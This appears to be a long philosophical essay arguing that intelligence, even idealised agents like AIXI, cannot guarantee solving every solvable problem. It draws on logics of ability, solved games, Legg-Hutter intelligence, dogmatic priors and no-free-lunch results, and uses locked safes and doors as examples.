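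Readers objected that we can also predict where a pinball will end up without knowing its path, and that a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on. One reader answered that we can predict the pinball's outcome from the odds at each bounce, but to predict Kasparov's win we have to know what he is trying to do. The thermostat is a better objection because it does select its actions according to a target. It suggests that predictable success is a sign of intelligence only when the obstacles are varied and difficult.

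The prediction about the airport also depends on more than the driver's mind. Yudkowsky says it assumes that the driver wants the passenger to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city, but he does not mention that the car has to start. We can ignore such conditions when they nearly always hold, and in chess the rules guarantee them, since both players begin with the same pieces. They need separate attention when someone predicts success at something no one has done before. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* makes this complaint about podcast guests who compare humans under AI to gorillas under humans. A guest whose only stated reason is that the machines will be much smarter still has to explain what the machines could accomplish and how that would give them power over people who may oppose them. It is reasonable to bet on Kasparov without knowing how he will win, but only because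 he has won many similar games.

The means-finding reading is therefore the better one. It has to include thinking of possible actions, predicting their results, and making choices while carrying out a plan, across many kinds of problem. Success is still the best evidence of intelligence in this sense, provided that the competitors had similar resources and enough attempts to make luck an unlikely explanation. Stalin may have been very intelligent in this sense, but his power does not settle how intelligent he was. Inheriting a billion dollars does not make anyone more intelligent. An intelligent parent will work out that a taxi is the best way to get to school, but will still need money for the fare.

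## Solvable in principle, solvable by someone, and solved

The inference that intelligence is enough to solve problems has three steps:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to find effective means to one's goals.
2. If a problem is solvable, effective means of solving it exist.
3. Therefore an agent with enough intelligence will solve any solvable problem.

A problem is solvable in principle if some course of action would solve it, whether or not anyone knows what it is or could carry it out. It is solvable for an agent if that agent could find and carry out a solution with the knowledge, time and resources it has or can get. It is solved only when somebody has carried out a solution and reached the goal. Effective means exist for every problem that is solvable in principle, but the conclusion is about problems that somebody solves.

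### What follows on each reading

If intelligence means success, the conclusion is true by definition, but every failure then counts as a failure of intelligence. The problem of winning a lottery is solvable in principle, because some ticket will win and anyone could have bought it. By this definition, anyone who bought a losing ticket was not intelligent enough. "Enough intelligence" may also be more than any agent could have, because every agent provably fails at some solvable problem.

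Yudkowsky's description of rationality as "systematized winning" sounds like the success reading. It came out of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Many philosophers think it is rational to take both boxes because the money is already in place, although people who do so nearly always leave with only a thousand dollars. Yudkowsky thought that if supposedly irrational people predictably do better, we should reconsider what we call rational. He was worried about people who repeatedly lose and console themselves that they were being reasonable.

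*Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, a later essay from the same online community, grants that the slogan was useful against people who cared more about rituals of logic than about their goals, but calls the short version, "rationality is winning", "a bit of a trap". Yudkowsky complained that some readers took him to mean that a rationalist would get everything they wanted without effort. Other readers objected that an agent can only choose the action with the best expected result, given what it knows, and that the actual result depends on other things too. The word "systematized" partly answers this objection. Losing repeatedly to people with the same information and resources is a reason to suspect one's way of choosing, but losing one lottery is not. The slogan is good advice for checking one's methods, but it gives no reason to think that a good method will always succeed.

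If intelligence is the capacity to find effective means to one's goals, the conclusion does not follow. An agent can have this capacity and still miss means that exist, just as a person with perfect eyesight cannot see a coin in a closed drawer. The conclusion follows only if the agent also has or can get the information that separates the means that work from those that don't, can work them out in time, and can carry them out with whatever help it needs from others. These conditions often hold, so the inference often gives the right answer. But the definition doesn't guarantee them, so we have to check them for each problem.

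### A safe with a six-digit code

Suppose a safe has a six-digit code that its owner picked at random. The problem of opening it is solvable in principle, because one of the million possible codes works. At five seconds per try, testing every code would take about 58 days without a break, and finding the right one would take about 29 days on average. Every code is equally likely and a failed try rules out only that code, so reasoning does not shorten the search, and a genius would need as long on average as a child who can count to a million.

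Now suppose that one wrong try locks the safe for good. The best reasoner in the world then has one chance in a million of opening it, the same chance as someone who presses six keys at random. The problem is just as solvable in principle as before, because the same million codes can be entered and the same one would work.

Intelligence matters when there is evidence to reason about. If six of the keys are visibly worn, the code probably uses each of those digits once, in one of 720 possible orders. Trying them all takes an hour, so noticing the wear saves up to 58 days. But if the safe allows only one try, someone who notices the wear still has only one chance in 720. A good reasoner learns more from the available evidence and has better ideas about where to look for more, but the evidence has to exist.

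A burglar doesn't need the code if he can drill through the door or persuade the owner to open it. This resembles Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson that creative agents find ways around steps that everyone else takes for granted. A more intelligent burglar will think of more alternatives, but drilling takes a drill and a few undisturbed hours, and persuasion takes an owner who is willing to listen. Whether the burglar can get any of these depends partly on circumstances that thinking can't change.

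When people say that intelligence solves problems, they may mean that it is always useful, sufficient, or necessary. The safe is a counterexample to all three claims. Intelligence is no use for finding the code when the code is random and the keys are unworn, so it isn't sufficient if there is only one try. It isn't necessary if tries are unlimited, because a patient child will open the safe within two months, as would a motor that stepped through the codes in order. It is still plausible that intelligence helps with most of the problems people care about, and that most hard problems require some intelligence from somebody at some stage, such as the person who built the motor.

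People often mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for another. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea, yet humans have outdone both inside metal shells they designed. This is excellent evidence that intelligence is useful, and some evidence that the human feats require it, since no other animal has managed them. It is not evidence that intelligence was sufficient, because the designers also needed metal, fuel, and many people to work on the shells.

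### Knowing that there is a way, and knowing the way

The difficulty with the safe has a precise logical form. In *Together We Know How to Achieve*, Naumov and Tao (2017) describe a traveller at a fork in the road, where a sign says that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. She must take one of them. She knows that one choice leads to prosperity, but she does not know which, so she does not know how to get there.

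There are two statements here that are easy to confuse:

- The agent knows that some action will work.
- There is some action that the agent knows will work.

We can spell out the difference by listing the situations the agent cannot rule out. For the traveller there are two, and for someone facing the safe there are a million, one for each code. The agent knows that some action will work if *each* situation has an action that works in it, even if the actions differ. For the agent to know of a particular action that it will work, that *single* action must work in all of them. Similarly, everyone has a mother, but it does not follow that one woman is everyone's mother. Philosophers call the weaker kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the stronger kind *de re*.

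A plan with many steps can sometimes turn the weaker kind of knowledge into the stronger. If wrong tries have no penalty, "type every code in order" is a single plan that works whatever the code is, so anyone with two months to spare knows how to open the safe. If one wrong try locks the safe for good, no such plan exists.

The same difference appears in the probabilities. Let W(a, s) be 1 if action a works in situation s and 0 if it does not, and let P(s) be the probability that the agent gives to s. The best chance of success for someone who has to choose before learning the code is

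max over a of Σₛ P(s) W(a, s) = 1/1,000,000.

The chance for someone who learns the code and then chooses is

Σₛ P(s) × [max over a of W(a, s)] = 1.

The two cases differ only in whether the agent picks the best action before or after finding out which situation it is in. Perfect reasoning gives the agent the best chance of success available before it knows the code, but the agent needs information to raise that chance to 1.

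Logicians who study what agents can achieve ran into this problem when they added knowledge to alternating-time temporal logic. This logic describes what a group can bring about whatever everyone else does, and it assumes that agents know what state they are in. The combined logic gave strange results, which Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate in *Constructive Knowledge* with a banker who knows the code of a safe and a robber who does not. The vault door closes on anyone who types a wrong code. The robber should not count as able to open the safe, but the combined logic accepted as a strategy any rule that assigns an action to each state, including "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001", and so on. This rule always works, so the robber counted as having a strategy, although he cannot follow it because the vault looks the same to him whatever the code is.

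Jamroga and Ågotnes show that the problem remains even if we allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Suppose the banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch. The strategy "Type 23087, regardless of anything" is uniform and would open the safe. The robber knows that some strategy like it would work, but he does not know which one.

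Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004) proposed two modified logics that take account of this difference between knowing that one has a suitable strategy and knowing the strategy itself. Jamroga (2004), in *Using Multiple Models of Reality*, writes the possibilities as formulas. If K means "the agent knows that", ∃F means "there is a uniform strategy F such that", and [F]Φ means that following F guarantees the goal Φ, then there are three conditions, each stronger than the one before:

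- ∃F [F]Φ: a winning strategy exists, though the agent may be unaware of it.
- K ∃F [F]Φ: the agent knows that a winning strategy exists.
- ∃F K [F]Φ: there is a strategy that the agent knows will win.

Jamroga argues that an agent making plans needs the strongest of these, and illustrates this with a card game. A player dealt an ace may keep it or trade it. Keeping it wins against one deal and trading it wins against another, but the player cannot tell which deal it is. No plan the player could follow guarantees a win before the deal, though one of the two choices is certain to win after it. If the existence of a winning strategy were enough for ability, the player would gain the ability to win just by being dealt a card, with no better idea of what to do.

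Jamroga's weakest condition is that effective means exist, and the strongest is that the agent will find them. The first implies the second when the agent can learn enough to tell which situation it is in, or when one plan works in every situation it might be in.

### Is being able to do something a kind of possibility?

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that an agent can lack the ability to do something even when it is possible for the agent to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* discusses his two examples. The first is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. Whatever happens is possible, so it was possible for this player to hit the bull, but Kenny denies that the player had the ability to do it.

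Kenny's other example is a pack of cards. He can pick out a card that is either red or black on request, but he cannot pick out a red card on request, nor a black one (assuming the cards are face down). Possibility is different, because if it is possible that a card will be red or black, then either it is possible that it will be red or it is possible that it will be black. Kenny concluded that ability is not any kind of possibility.

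The darts player is easier to handle, because some standard logics of possibility omit the rule that whatever happens is possible. But even the weakest standard logic includes the rule that the card example violates. Mark Brown solves this by considering sets of possible outcomes instead of single ones. Roughly, an agent can do something if some available choice leads to it in every possible outcome of that choice. Any card that Kenny draws will be red or black however the pack is arranged, but no card is sure to be red. The one-try safe fails the same condition, which requires a single action that works in every situation.

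Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, defends the link between ability and possibility by distinguishing two meanings of "can". Maisy is standing in front of a safe and doesn't know its combination, which is 448-961-5237. She can dial that number, which would open the safe, so in one sense she can open it. Schwarz calls this an *effective* ability. In the more usual sense she can't, because she can't open it simply by deciding to. Schwarz calls the ability she lacks a *transparent* ability. In the effective sense, the bad darts player can hit the bull and Kenny can draw a red card. Schwarz thinks Kenny's examples seem convincing because people usually hear "can" in the transparent sense.

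Whether Kenny or Schwarz is right about the word "can" makes no difference to the inference. If ability requires only possibility, Maisy is able to open the safe, but this gives us no reason to expect that she will. Schwarz connects the transparent sense with advice. If opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, telling Maisy to dial 448-961-5237 would help, but telling her to open the safe would be useless. Assuring her that her problem has a solution would be equally useless.

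Another of Schwarz's examples shows that Jamroga's strongest condition is too demanding as a general test of what someone can do. Dotty is in a room with one door, which she wrongly believes is locked. There is no action that she knows will get her out, but she can plainly leave, because she only has to try the door. If there were three doors, and trying a locked one set off an alarm and locked the others, she could get out only by luck. Dotty needs to know which action would work if any would. Similarly, the parent with the dead car battery does not know whether the shop has the right battery in stock, but knows whom to telephone to find out. A problem can therefore be solvable for an agent that is far from certain of success.

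### Hex, checkers and chess

Researchers can sometimes prove how a game will end if both sides play perfectly, even though they have no strategy for achieving that result. They call such a game ultra-weakly solved. They call a game weakly solved when they also have such a strategy from the opening position, and strongly solved when they have worked out the result of every position that can arise.

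Large boards in the game of Hex are ultra-weakly solved. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain of their own stones. Once the board is full, exactly one of them has succeeded, so there are no draws. In a finite two-player game without draws, chance or hidden information, one player must have a winning strategy.

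Suppose the second player had the winning strategy. The first player could then put a stone anywhere, pretend to be the second player, and follow that strategy. If it required the cell that the extra stone already occupied, the first player could put another stone anywhere. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win. But the players cannot both win, so the first player must have the winning strategy.

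This argument shows that the first player has a winning strategy on a board of any size, but it does not identify a single good move. Someone who understands it perfectly can still have no idea where to put the first stone on a large board.

The robber lacks a fact about the world, while the Hex player has all the relevant facts, because the winning strategy follows from the rules. The logics of knowing how to play do not represent the Hex player's kind of ignorance well. In these logics, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation it can't rule out. There is only one situation here, so the Hex player counts as knowing how to win. The logics describe what an agent could do if thinking took no time. More or faster thinking could solve the Hex player's problem, and in this respect that problem suits the inference much better than the safe does.

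Checkers was weakly solved in 2007, when a team at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and the computation had run on dozens of computers, with some interruptions, since 1989. The team worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. It also searched forwards from the opening until it reached positions it had already solved. This search could skip most of the possible positions, because showing that a player can avoid losing requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

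The result is a strategy that never loses with either colour, but it does not always show how to win after the opponent makes a mistake. The researchers also stored only the top of the proof, about ten million positions, because the whole proof would have taken up many tens of terabytes. When a line of play goes past the stored part, the program has to work out the rest again, which takes about two minutes per search.

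People had called checkers "solved" long before this. In 1963 a program written by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel won one game against a capable player, and people exaggerated the achievement as they retold the story. The world champion Marion Tinsley had no proof that checkers is a draw, yet he lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. For most practical purposes, playing as well as Tinsley did is enough. Nobody planning a bridge or a vaccination campaign needs a strategy that provably works against every possible opponent, so an argument that intelligence is insufficient should not rest on that standard.

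Chess was still unsolved in all three senses in the spring of 2026, according to the chess site Caissly. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, but nobody has proved it. We know that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. Like Kenny with his cards, we can be sure that one of these is true without being able to say which. Antichess, in which players try to lose all their pieces, is weakly solved, and White can force a win by starting with a pawn to e3.

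However, researchers have solved every chess position with seven pieces or fewer and stored the results in databases called tablebases. *What if chess would be solved?*, a light-hearted post on the chess site Lichess, mentions that an eight-piece tablebase is now available there too. In the sixth game of the 2021 world championship, Ian Nepomniachtchi captured a pawn on move 115, leaving seven pieces on the board. From then on, spectators with a tablebase could see that the position was a draw and check every possible move, but the players could not look up the solution. About fifteen moves later, Nepomniachtchi made a losing move, and Magnus Carlsen won.

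### Deutsch's claim that problems are soluble

The physicist David Deutsch gives the best-known argument for optimism about whether problems can be solved. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he holds that problems are inevitable but soluble, because any physical change we might want is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. He argues that if the known laws permitted a change that nobody could bring about, whatever they knew, this would itself be a regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, so this one would have to follow from some law, and that law would forbid the change.

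If Deutsch is right, people can eventually do anything that physics allows. No disease would then be incurable merely because it is too complicated for humans to understand, and people would have a reason to keep working on a problem after many failures.

But Deutsch's principle is about what people could achieve with the right knowledge, and it does not imply that they will get it. Anyone who knows the code can open the safe, so the safe fits the principle, but the robber doesn't know the code and still can't open it. The principle also sets no time limit. A cure found in 300 years would show that the disease was curable, but it would be too late for anyone who has the disease now. Deutsch accepts this, and does not think that progress is guaranteed. On his account, people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticizing and testing them, and to keep making progress they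 need matter, energy and evidence as well as thought.

Deutsch's optimism also rests on the view that human beings are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement describes human intelligence as not universal, but they mean what people can do with their brains alone. Their example is that people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of a game. Deutsch allows people to use computers, notebooks and as much time as they need, and under those conditions people have produced superhuman chess by writing the programs. Both views could therefore be true, and neither implies that someone facing a particular problem with a deadline will solve it.

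### What lies between solvable and solved

An agent needs several things to solve a solvable problem, and one of them is information. Sometimes this is very easy to get. Suppose a blind man in a room with a toggle switch wants to make sure that the light is on. He should press the switch only if the light is off, and he can find out whether it is by asking anyone who can see. At other times the only person who knows the information will not share it, or nobody knows it yet because nobody has done the experiment.

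Computation is a separate requirement. The rules of chess fit on a page and contain all the information needed to work out perfect play, but nobody has yet done so. Intelligence helps most directly with computation, because a better method can replace an enormous amount of searching, though how much varies greatly from one problem to another.

An agent that knows what to do also needs the means to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two equally good, trained tennis players. One is standing at the service line with a racquet and ball, and the other has neither and is miles from a court. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability to serve now. The second could not make up for the missing racquet by understanding tennis better, although a resourceful player might manage to borrow one.

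Many solutions also need several people to act together. Jamroga describes a game in which two players each show heads or tails and win if they show the same side. Both know this, and each knows that the other knows it. Unless they can talk or already share a convention, they have no sure way to win. More intelligence would not tell either player which side to choose, because the two solutions are equally good. The people who find a solution also need not be the ones who carry it out. Jamroga and Ågotnes point out that a company can hire consultants to work out a plan, provided that its own managers and employees can follow it.

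Finally, somebody has to be willing to act. Schwarz gives the example of a person so afraid of spiders that advising them to pick one up is pointless, even though the spider is within reach and they know how to do it. Other people's willingness matters as much as one's own. The banker knows the code and could open the safe in five seconds, but does not want to do so for a robber, so the robber's best plan is to bribe or threaten the banker.

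## Why no agent can solve every solvable problem

An agent with unlimited time and computing power would still fail at some solvable problems. Two situations can look exactly alike to it but require opposite actions, so whatever it does will be wrong in one of them. This can be proved with the mathematical version of Legg and Hutter's definition, because it identifies a theoretical agent with the highest possible score, and even that agent fails at some solvable problems.

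### A score over all environments

Legg and Hutter give each policy π (the Greek letter pi) the score

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here μ (mu) is an environment, which includes the goal because it also produces the rewards. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate.

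These include games of chance, because a computer can simulate a coin with the right odds even though it can't predict how a real coin will land. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess.

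There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program, since each bit has two possible values. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's counts 1/1,024 as much. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Both rules fit the four numbers, but testers mark 10 as correct because "add two" is simpler. Legg and Hutter wanted their score to reward agents, on average, for guessing in this way.

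AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter (2000) introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gets the highest possible score. At each step it considers every environment that fits what it has observed so far, weights them by simplicity, works out all the ways the future could go, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. But it is a good test of whether a problem being solvable means that an intelligent enough agent will solve it, because we can't blame AIXI's failures on slow thinking.

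AIXI still fails at some problems, because even the highest score is only an average. Legg and Hutter wrote in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) that an agent can be intelligent without being the best in any particular environment, especially while it is still learning. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, add that a specialized program may beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks, and that AIXI is sure to do better only when the set is broad enough. They expect even an AI that outperforms large organizations of human experts to be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

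Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper describes a game in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" If you say yes, he gives you the note, and if you say no, he keeps it. After a little experimenting, you have good reason to say yes every time. But the man has decided to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. The problem is solvable, since a player who said no only to that note would leave with $190. A very unintelligent player might do so by what Legg and Hutter call "dumb luck". They conclude that intelligence consists in taking the actions one would expect to succeed, even if those actions sometimes fail. This conclusion treats intelligence as finding effective means to one's goals, although the wording of their definition suggests otherwise.

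### Two doors

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter proposed to call an agent universal if, among other things, it could "solve any solvable problem". A few pages later he described a pair of problems that no agent can be sure of solving. This limit holds even if the man with the gun is a freak case that a better agent might somehow allow for.

An agent stands in front of two unmarked doors and has to go through one of them, which will lock behind it. In the first world, the left door leads to the full reward for ever and the right door leads to no reward for ever. In the second world, the doors are the other way round. Each world has a perfect policy, and a very simple one: go left in the first world and right in the second. But the agent sees the same thing in both worlds until it has chosen, so it has to choose in the same way in both. If it goes left with probability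 p, then

chance of success in the first world + chance of success in the second world = p + (1 − p) = 1.

An agent that always goes left succeeds in one world and fails in the other. An agent that tosses a coin has an even chance in each. No agent, including AIXI, can have a better than even chance in both. With a hundred doors and a hundred worlds, the agent's chances across the worlds still add up to 1, so in at least one world its chance is at most 1 per cent. The safe that allows only one try is the same problem with a million doors.

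If an agent has good reason to think the first world is 90 per cent likely, it should go left, and it will usually succeed. Intelligence helps a great deal in finding and weighing such reasons. But an agent that goes left will still fail in the second world, where the problem is just as solvable.

The example depends on the doors being unmarked and on the lock. If smoke were coming from under the bad door, "avoid the smoke" would be a single policy that worked in both worlds, and a more observant agent would be more likely to think of it. If the agent could walk back out, it would lose one turn by choosing wrong. Hutter thought it unfair to blame an agent for everything it loses through one uninformed choice, and suggested counting wrong decisions instead. By this count, an agent behind the wrong door has made one mistake and will never make another, because nothing it does there makes any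 difference. That may be a fair way to grade the agent's thinking, but the agent still hasn't solved its problem.

Hutter also reports a positive result about classes of environments in which a single policy would, in the long run, earn close to the best possible average reward in every environment. An agent that reasons as AIXI does, but considers only the environments in such a class, will do so too. Such classes include slot machines with unknown odds, many repeated games, and tasks like sorting pictures into categories. In all of these an agent can make up for its early mistakes. Probably the most that can be saved of the original inference is that if one policy would work for every problem in a class, a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn to do as well. It isn't enough for each problem to have a working policy of its own.

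### A sequence that does the opposite

A second proof doesn't need locked doors, and it gives the agent unlimited tries. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether one program could learn to predict every sequence of 0s and 1s that a computer can generate. The program receives the bits so far and predicts the next one. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the program eventually stopped making mistakes.

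No program can correctly predict every sequence of bits. For any program that predicts the next bit from the earlier ones, we can build a sequence by making each bit the opposite of what the program predicts. The program is then wrong about every bit.

Suppose the predictor starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. Its first guess is 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a simple pattern. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but we could use the same method to build a different sequence that defeats that predictor too.

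A second program can easily predict the sequence that defeats a predictor. It runs the predictor and gives the opposite answer, which is always right for that sequence, and it needs to be only slightly longer than the predictor. Every sequence that a computer can generate has a perfect predictor, since the program that generates it can also supply the next bit. As with the doors, each problem has a solution but no agent solves them all. Mathematicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's method of going down the diagonal of a list of numbers and changing one digit of each to produce a number that isn't on the list.

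Guessing at random doesn't help the predictor much. Whoever builds the sequence can work out which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one down, so the predictor will be right no more than about half the time.

Opponents try to contradict our predictions, though nature usually doesn't. Suppose a footballer decides where to aim a penalty by a fixed line of reasoning, and the goalkeeper knows him well enough to repeat it. The goalkeeper will dive the right way every time. A teammate who aimed at the other corner would score, so someone else could easily solve the problem. The footballer could toss a coin, which would give him an even chance of sending the goalkeeper the wrong way, but he can't reason his way to a reliably better corner if the goalkeeper can follow the same reasoning.

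Legg also found that, for any number n, there is a predictor that learns every sequence whose shortest program is at most n bits long, but any such predictor must itself be roughly n bits long or longer. Programmers can therefore build more into a predictor so that it fails only on more complicated sequences, but they can't eliminate the failures.

Ray Solomonoff's theoretical method of prediction, on which AIXI is based, learns every computable sequence. The diagonal argument doesn't apply to it because no computer can run it. Even agents of this kind fail at the two doors, because they lack the evidence they need.

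### Starting from a bad guess

AIXI assigns a probability to each possible environment before it observes anything. These probabilities depend on the lengths of the programs that describe the environments, which in turn depend on the programming language. An environment that takes a thousand lines to describe in one language might take a single word in another that has a built-in command for it. The choice of language hardly matters for an agent that only makes predictions, if those predictions don't affect anything, because changing the language adds only a limited number of mistakes. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of language can ruin the performance of an agent that acts.

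In Leike and Hutter's main example, the language makes it very easy to describe a world that punishes the agent for ever if it breaks a fixed rule even once. AIXI therefore begins by believing that it probably lives in such a world, a starting belief they call the dogmatic prior. As long as it obeys the rule, it sees exactly what it would see if there were no punishment, so its experience never gives it a reason to change this belief. Suppose that obeying brings a reward of 0.3 a day and that breaking the rule would in fact bring 0.9. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that breaking the rule means 0 for ever, it expects only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 a day from breaking it. It will therefore obey for the rest of its life, and would break the rule only if obeying brought less than 0.09 a day.

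They apply it to a game that pays one point for each correctly predicted bit. If the rule of conduct gets every third bit right, AIXI can follow it forever and earn a third of the points, although tossing a coin would earn half. One of their results is headed "Some AIXIs are Stupid". Another shows that, in a suitable language, doing nothing gets almost the highest possible intelligence score. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

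Leike and Hutter accept that these languages are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which ones are natural. Requiring a language to be easy to translate into some standard language doesn't solve this, because we would still have to choose the standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the dogmatic prior but still treats AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent.

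Another remedy is to make the agent sometimes try actions just to explore. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that does this, and in the long run its average performance approaches the best possible, whatever the language. But it has to take some actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Also, "the best possible" means the best possible from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent that has gone through the wrong door still meets this standard, because no agent could do better in that room.

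The obedient agent's timidity serves it well in worlds where the punishment is real, while an agent that explores in those worlds is ruined. An agent can find out whether the punishment is real only by breaking the rule, so this is the same problem as the two doors.

### Which possibilities to take seriously

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) approve of judging agents by their decisions across a wide range of environments, but they object to giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. People also disagree about what counts as simple. Dominitz and Manski think intelligence lies largely in drawing up a realistic list of possibilities. An agent can get this list wrong by leaving out possibilities it has no grounds to exclude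 or by including ones that its knowledge rules out.

Even with a realistic list, the agent may not be able to tell which possibility is true. Suppose 60 per cent of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and half of them say yes. Then 30 per cent of the whole group said yes and 40 per cent said nothing, so the true share could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent. Surveying ten times as many people doesn't narrow that range if the same proportion stays silent. American election polls commonly have response rates below 2 per cent. If half of those who answer support a candidate, then judging from the answers alone, the candidate's support could be anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent.

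Pollsters usually get much closer than that, because they assume that people who don't answer resemble people of the same age, education and so on who do. That may be a good assumption, but pollsters can't check it from the answers alone. They need other evidence, just as researchers studying income might look up the tax records of people who refused to state theirs. Dominitz and Manski see no sign so far that the dominant kind of AI will outperform people at such problems. That forecast may be wrong, since a more intelligent researcher might well think of the tax records sooner or find a better assumption. But any agent that has only the survey is left with the same interval, from 30 to 70 per cent.

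When an agent can't narrow the possibilities down, there is often no single right choice. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that situations with one decision rule that is best whatever the truth are "rare and uninteresting". Suppose a hundred patients all have the same disease, which may be bacterial or viral. One drug will save all of them if it is bacterial and none if it is viral. A second drug will save 40 either way. Three doctors might reason as follows:

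- The first wants the best result in the worst case, and chooses the second drug, which saves at least 40.
- The second wants to fall as little as possible short of the best choice. The first drug could save 40 fewer patients than the alternative, while the second could save 60 fewer, so this doctor chooses the first drug.
- The third wants to save the most patients on average, and chooses the first drug if the chance that the disease is bacterial is above 40 per cent.

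Decision theorists regard all three rules as reasonable. Being more intelligent wouldn't help the doctors choose among them, but a test for bacteria would settle the question.

### No free lunch

A well-known theorem seems to show that intelligence is no use at all. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods that never try the same thing twice do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem given the same weight. They called this the no-free-lunch theorem because a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

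We can see how this works with sequences of two bits. The predictor sees the first bit and guesses the second. There are four possible sequences, and only four fixed rules for guessing:

| Guess for the second bit | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | right | wrong | wrong | right | 2 of 4 |
| Opposite of the first | wrong | right | right | wrong | 2 of 4 |
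| Always 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong | 2 of 4 |
| Always 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right | 2 of 4 |

The result also holds for longer sequences. Whatever the first thousand bits are, half of the possible sequences that start with them continue with a 0 and half with a 1. If all sequences are equally likely, the earlier bits give no information about the next one, and even a very intelligent agent has only a 50% chance of predicting it correctly.

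According to Legg and Hutter, Bruce Edmonds used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. They reply that it doesn't apply to their score, which weights environments unequally. With unequal weights, one guessing rule can do much better than another. If the sequences 00 and 11 each occur 40 per cent of the time, and 01 and 10 each occur 10 per cent, then guessing that the second digit matches the first is right 80 per cent of the time, while guessing that it differs is right only 20 per cent.

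The real world is plainly more like this second case. Nearly all long sequences are patternless noise, and fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. If the world were a typical sequence, a stove that burned you yesterday would be no more likely than anything else to burn you today. People do learn about stoves, so their world must have some structure. This reply also avoids Dominitz and Manski's criticism, because it requires only that some patterns continue, not that the simplest explanation is the most likely.

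The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt that intelligence is useful, or that one agent could be better than another at nearly everything people care about. But the structure of the world doesn't imply that enough intelligence will solve any solvable problem. The two worlds with the doors are both very simple, and equally so, which means an agent that prefers simple hypotheses has hardly any reason to favour one over the other.

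Goals raise a similar difficulty. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) imagine an agent whose goal includes every possible goal, and point out that whatever it did for some of these goals would harm others. Getting a child to school, for example, defeats the goal of keeping the child at home. An agent can be effective only from some particular point of view. They think a theory of general intelligence should explain how agents come to have a point of view, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition assumes that they already have one.

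### Forecasts that cost a digit a step

In the cases so far, the agent has lacked some fact that nobody gave it. In some systems, an agent can know all the rules and measure everything very accurately and still run out of information.

A simple rule takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by ten, and drops whatever is in front of the decimal point. Starting from 0.314159, this gives 0.14159, then 0.4159, and so on. Suppose the starting number has endless digits and we have measured only the first six. After six steps, all the digits we measured are gone, and the value could be anything between 0 and 1. The rule involves no chance, but even the best reasoner can't predict that value any better than anyone else with the same measurement.

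Any error in the measurement grows tenfold at each step:

error after n steps = starting error × 10ⁿ.

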